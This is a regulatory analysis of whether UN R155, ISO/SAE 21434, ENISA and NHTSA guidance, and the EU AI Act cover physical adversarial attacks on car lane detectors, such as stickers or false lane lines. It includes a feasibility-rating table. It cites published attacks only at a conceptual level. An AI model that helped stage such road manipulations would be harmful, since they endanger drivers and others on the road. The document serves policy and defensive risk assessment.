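| 6.1 | Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source | Verify that messages are authentic and intact |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
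| 20.4 | Falsified driving data, such as mileage or speed | Access control; comparing different sources could also help |
| 32.1 | Unauthorized hardware, or manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorized access |

Entries 4.1 and 6.1 appear under communication channels. A cryptographic signature can prove who sent a message from another car, but a painted line can't carry one. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records that UN regulators revised the spoofing examples in a supplement that took effect in January 2024. The debate before the revision was about messages, not camera images. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a representative of SAE International discussed cryptographic authentication as a remedy and worried that the annex might restrict how makers design their systems.

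Entry 16.3 is ambiguous. If "sensors" means any sensor, the entry could cover a laser that blinds a camera. But it comes under a heading about manipulating the car's connectivity, and controls on remote access would not stop a laser or a sticker.

Entry 32.1 is the nearest match. Its example is a magnet used to tamper with a magnetic field sensor on the gearbox. The sensor correctly measures a field that someone has falsified, much as a camera correctly records a false lane line. Tampering with the gearbox sensor requires access to the car, so preventing that access is a sensible defense, but it does not stop someone from making a false lane line on the road with white tape.

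Comparing different sources of information, which the annex mentions beside entry 20.4, would be more useful. Several research teams have proposed this, for instance by checking the lane the camera detects against a map. But R155 says only that such comparison "could" mitigate manipulation of sensors or transmitted data, and pairs it with threats such as mileage fraud. A manufacturer can meet the requirements for that entry without checking detected lane lines against another source.

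### Does "any other relevant risk" include the road?

R155 requires the maker to consider "any other relevant risk" beyond those on the list. The argument that this includes altered roads relies mainly on the regulation's definitions. R155 defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organization or an individual, and a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit. If three stickers can cause a lane detector to direct a car into the oncoming lane, the stickers are a threat and the detector's susceptibility to them is a vulnerability. The maker must also update its assessment as new threats emerge, and it would have difficulty claiming that it did not know about a published attack on its own car.

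The argument that R155 doesn't cover manipulated scenes starts with its definition of cyber security, which is protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Stickers don't disable any component or falsify any message. R155 doesn't define "cyber threat", but its examples all involve computers, data, electronic hardware or the people who handle them. The assessment must cover the car's interactions with external systems, but that term more naturally refers to a server or a charging station than to a strip of paint.

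R155 can be read broadly enough to cover an altered road, since the camera and its computer are electronic components and the attack exploits a weakness in them. But authorities don't have to read it that way. An authority must refuse approval if a maker omits a threat that R155 lists. R155 lists no example of an altered road, so the authority must first decide that the risk is relevant before it can refuse approval for that omission.

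The rules also give makers a reason to leave altered roads out of their risk assessments. A maker must protect the vehicle against every risk in its assessment, so including altered roads obliges it to act on them. The rules require only "proportionate" measures, and a maker could argue that the risk is small because none of the Tesla crashes that NTSB and NHTSA investigated involved an attacker. Makers don't normally publish their assessments, so outsiders can't tell which makers have considered altered roads.

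### Rating an altered lane line under ISO/SAE 21434

R155 doesn't specify how to rate a risk. Most makers use ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity engineering standard. The UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, states in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the standard's requirements map closely onto those of R155. R155 also mentions ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard as examples of what an authority's assessors should know.

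The method is called threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers identify the things in the car worth protecting, called assets, and describe the damage that could follow if someone compromised them. They then work out how an attacker could cause the damage, rate the impact of the damage and the feasibility of the attack, and combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. Finally, they decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it.

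The choice of assets can determine the outcome of a threat analysis before the analyst rates any risks. A sticker on the road corrupts the car's estimate of where its lane is, but the camera images still accurately show the road. An analyst who treats only the images as an asset will therefore find no harm. Listing only data, software and hardware may lead an analyst to overlook the lane estimate.

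If the analyst does list it, one case to rate is a disguised patch that steers a car into oncoming traffic. The standard rates safety, financial, operational and privacy impact separately, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Its safety scale follows the severity classes in ISO 26262. Becker and colleagues put a head-on crash in the highest of those classes, so the patch's safety impact is severe.

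Feasibility takes the place of ISO 26262's exposure rating, since nobody can estimate how often an attacker will strike. In one of ISO/SAE 21434's methods, analysts assign points for what the attacker needs, and more points mean a harder attack. A total of 13 or less makes feasibility high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table shows ratings for the same patch under three assumptions, using the standard's point scales, but the ratings are only illustrative.

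| What the attacker needs | Secret software, method not yet known | Public software | Method already worked out and shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 1 week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 4 | Standard: 0 |
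| **Total** | **38** | **18** | **8** |
| **Feasibility** | **Very low** | **Medium** | **High** |
| **Risk value, for a severe impact** | **2** | **4** | **5** |

The risk values come from the standard's example matrix, which companies may replace with their own. The middle column matches the assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues, who rated the feasibility of an attack using a crafted object in the scene as medium and the overall risk as high.

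The car and the road are the same in the first and last columns. The risk rises from 2 to 5 because someone has done the research and shared it. A maker's rating of the patch from the first year of a car's development could therefore be badly out of date by the time the car is on sale, which is why R155's duty to keep the assessment current matters.

The standard also permits a quicker method that rates feasibility by the kind of access an attacker needs, from high for network access to very low for physical access. The patch would probably count as physical, although the attacker never touches the car, and its risk value would then be 2 in every column. Two competent teams following the standard could therefore disagree about whether the patch deserves attention.

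### Guidance that names the threat

Two official documents are more specific than R155, but neither is binding.

In February 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Cybersecurity challenges in the uptake of artificial intelligence in autonomous driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), which examines where self-driving vehicles use AI and how someone could attack it. When announcing the study, ENISA gave paint on the road and stickers on a stop sign as examples of deliberate attacks on a vehicle's AI. It recommended regular security assessments of AI components throughout their life, continuous risk assessment informed by intelligence about new threats, and better preparation for incidents.

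The study's main argument is that the usual ways of securing a car's digital systems are not enough. *Groups outline cybersecurity risks for AI in autonomous vehicles* (2021), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, says carmakers must consider problems specific to AI across the whole supply chain. The supply chain matters because a carmaker often buys its lane detector from a supplier and may know little about the images used to train it. R155 requires carmakers to manage risks from suppliers, but a carmaker that asks only about encryption and software bugs would not learn how the detector responds to stickers.

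The American guidance came out in September 2022, after a draft in January 2021. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) has a short section on sensors, which calls the manipulation of sensor data "an emerging area of cybersecurity". It advises manufacturers to consider five examples:

- false satellite-positioning signals;
- altered road signs;
- jamming or spoofing of lidar and radar;
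- blinding of cameras;
- "excitation of machine learning false positives", meaning false detections that someone causes on purpose.

NHTSA cites McAfee's experiment with tape on a speed-limit sign for the altered signs, and Keen Security Lab's report on the Tesla for the false positives. The agency advised the industry to consider an attack that Tesla had called "not a real-world concern" three years earlier.

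Blinding the camera is the only attack on the list that hides a real object or lane line. NHTSA introduces its examples with "such as", so a maker that follows the guidance should consider other attacks of this kind too. The guidance also advises makers to put the safety of people in and around the car first when they assess risks, and to remove unreasonable risks through design or reduce them to an acceptable level.

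But NHTSA describes the whole document as "non-binding and voluntary" and leaves each company to decide whether and how to apply it. It contains no test for sensor manipulation and sets no minimum level of robustness. A company could truthfully say it had considered the risk of stickers after discussing them at one meeting and deciding that attentive drivers make them harmless.

### Why the AI Act's robustness duties stop short of cars

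Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behavior. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "adversarial examples". A maker subject to this article would find it hard to justify ignoring road patches.

Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved cars. Annex I of the Act lists existing EU product laws in two sections. Section A covers products, such as toys and lifts, that must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly. Section B covers products with their own approval regimes, including cars. According to *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Article 15 is not among them.

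The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems may still reach cars indirectly. The Act's last chapter, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, adds a sentence to each of several vehicle laws. The motorcycle version, given in DATUREX's *Art. 104 AI Act*, requires the European Commission to take these requirements "into account" when it adopts more detailed rules on AI safety components. Similar wording applies to cars. The duty falls on the Commission rather than carmakers, applies only when the Commission writes new rules, and is weaker than a duty to adopt the requirements.

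For cars, the sentence appears in two laws. In Regulation 2019/2144, which also made emergency braking compulsory, it applies only to rules for automated vehicles. The Commission's existing rules of that kind cover fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on a fixed route and cars that park themselves, but not Level 2 systems. In Regulation 2018/858, the general law on vehicle approval, the sentence is not limited to automated vehicles, so it could eventually affect driver assistance.

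The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment keeps cars in Section B and adds an article that lets member states allow real-world tests of AI systems in that section, to check whether the systems meet the Act's requirements. According to its preamble, the laws in Section B will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

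That phrase contrasts with the treatment of machinery, which the same amendment moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must write the Act's requirements into machinery law so that they apply by August 2, 2028. The preamble gives no such date for cars. The law may therefore require measures against adversarial examples for an industrial robot's vision system before it does for a car's lane detector.

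The amendment also changed the definition of a "safety component", and the sentence in the vehicle laws covers only AI that meets this definition. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which fits emergency braking. It also qualifies if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. Lane centering probably needs this second route, because under the preamble, systems meant solely for assistance, automation or convenience don't have a safety function. It is still undecided whether a network that follows a sticker while working as built has failed. In May 2026 the European Commission opened its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) for comment, but guidelines on classification wouldn't bring cars under Article 15.

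The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's other recent law on digital products, does not fill the gap either, because it exempts vehicles covered by Regulation 2019/2144.

### Newer rules for driver assistance and automated driving

The most relevant new rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver control assistance systems, the UN's term for systems at roughly Level 2. It sets requirements for keeping the driver engaged and for how the system behaves at its limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking, a manufacturer must demonstrate its safety management system to the approval authority every three years and report annually on how the function performs in use.

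The annual reports could alert an authority to an altered road, but only if the manufacturer recognized what had happened. An intrusion into the car's software may leave traces in its records, but after a false lane line, the records would show that the car detected a lane and followed it. Unless the car kept the camera images, an engineer might classify the event as an ordinary perception error. R155 requires data that would let investigators analyze attempted attacks, but it doesn't specify that the data must include images.

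R155 is under revision. The proposals that GlobalAutoRegs logged for April and May 2026 cover vehicles that several companies build in stages, equipment with negligible risk, and how authorities divide their work. The United Kingdom also proposed additions to Annex 5 for automated vehicles, because a hacked fleet operator could send such a vehicle unauthorized requests. The same working group reviewed the cybersecurity requirements in the UN's new rules for automated driving. None of the published summaries mentions altered signs or lane markings.

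The British proposal shows that regulators can extend the annex when they learn of a new kind of risk. An entry for manipulated scenes could require the maker to test published attacks on its own system and explain the results, without prescribing a technical solution. An authority could then refuse approval to a maker that had done neither.

China deals with driver assistance and cybersecurity separately. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, meant to apply to new models from 2027. The draft emphasizes monitoring the driver's hands and eyes, and testing on tracks and public roads. A mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new models since January 2026. Like R155, it combines a management system with requirements for the vehicle. It groups the technical requirements under external connections, communications,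 software updates and data, and a false lane line doesn't fit easily under any of these headings.

### Approval before sale and investigation afterwards

Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, as Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* explains. Someone outside the company therefore examines the cybersecurity risk assessment while the maker can still change the design. An assessor who had read about the Tesla stickers could ask what the maker had done about them.

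How much the assessor sees depends partly on how authorities divide the work. Currently, one authority may certify the company's management system and another approve the vehicle. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed that the same authority do both, so that it could judge the management system and the vehicle together. An earlier British comment warned of major consequences for makers that deal with several authorities.

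The United States has no such examination. Makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards. On September 3, 2026, the day Tesla began using its Cybercab commercially in Austin, Texas, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how the company had certified the car, which has no steering wheel or pedals (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The inquiry doesn't concern cybersecurity, but it shows that under self-certification a car can enter commercial use before the agency has reviewed its certification.

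There is no federal cybersecurity standard for manufacturers to certify vehicles against. NHTSA's main power is over defects, and it can use that power against security weaknesses that no standard covers. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers demonstrated that they could take control of a Jeep over the internet, although the company knew of no customer's car that had been hacked that way.

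No case has tested whether the agency would treat an easily fooled lane detector the same way. The Jeep's weakness let an attacker reach many cars from far away, and a software update fixed it. A road patch affects only cars that pass it, and no one has shown a complete fix for the weakness it exploits. Tesla would no doubt repeat that the driver is responsible. But NHTSA's 2022 guidance listed altered signs and false positives in learned models as risks to consider, so a carmaker would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen them.
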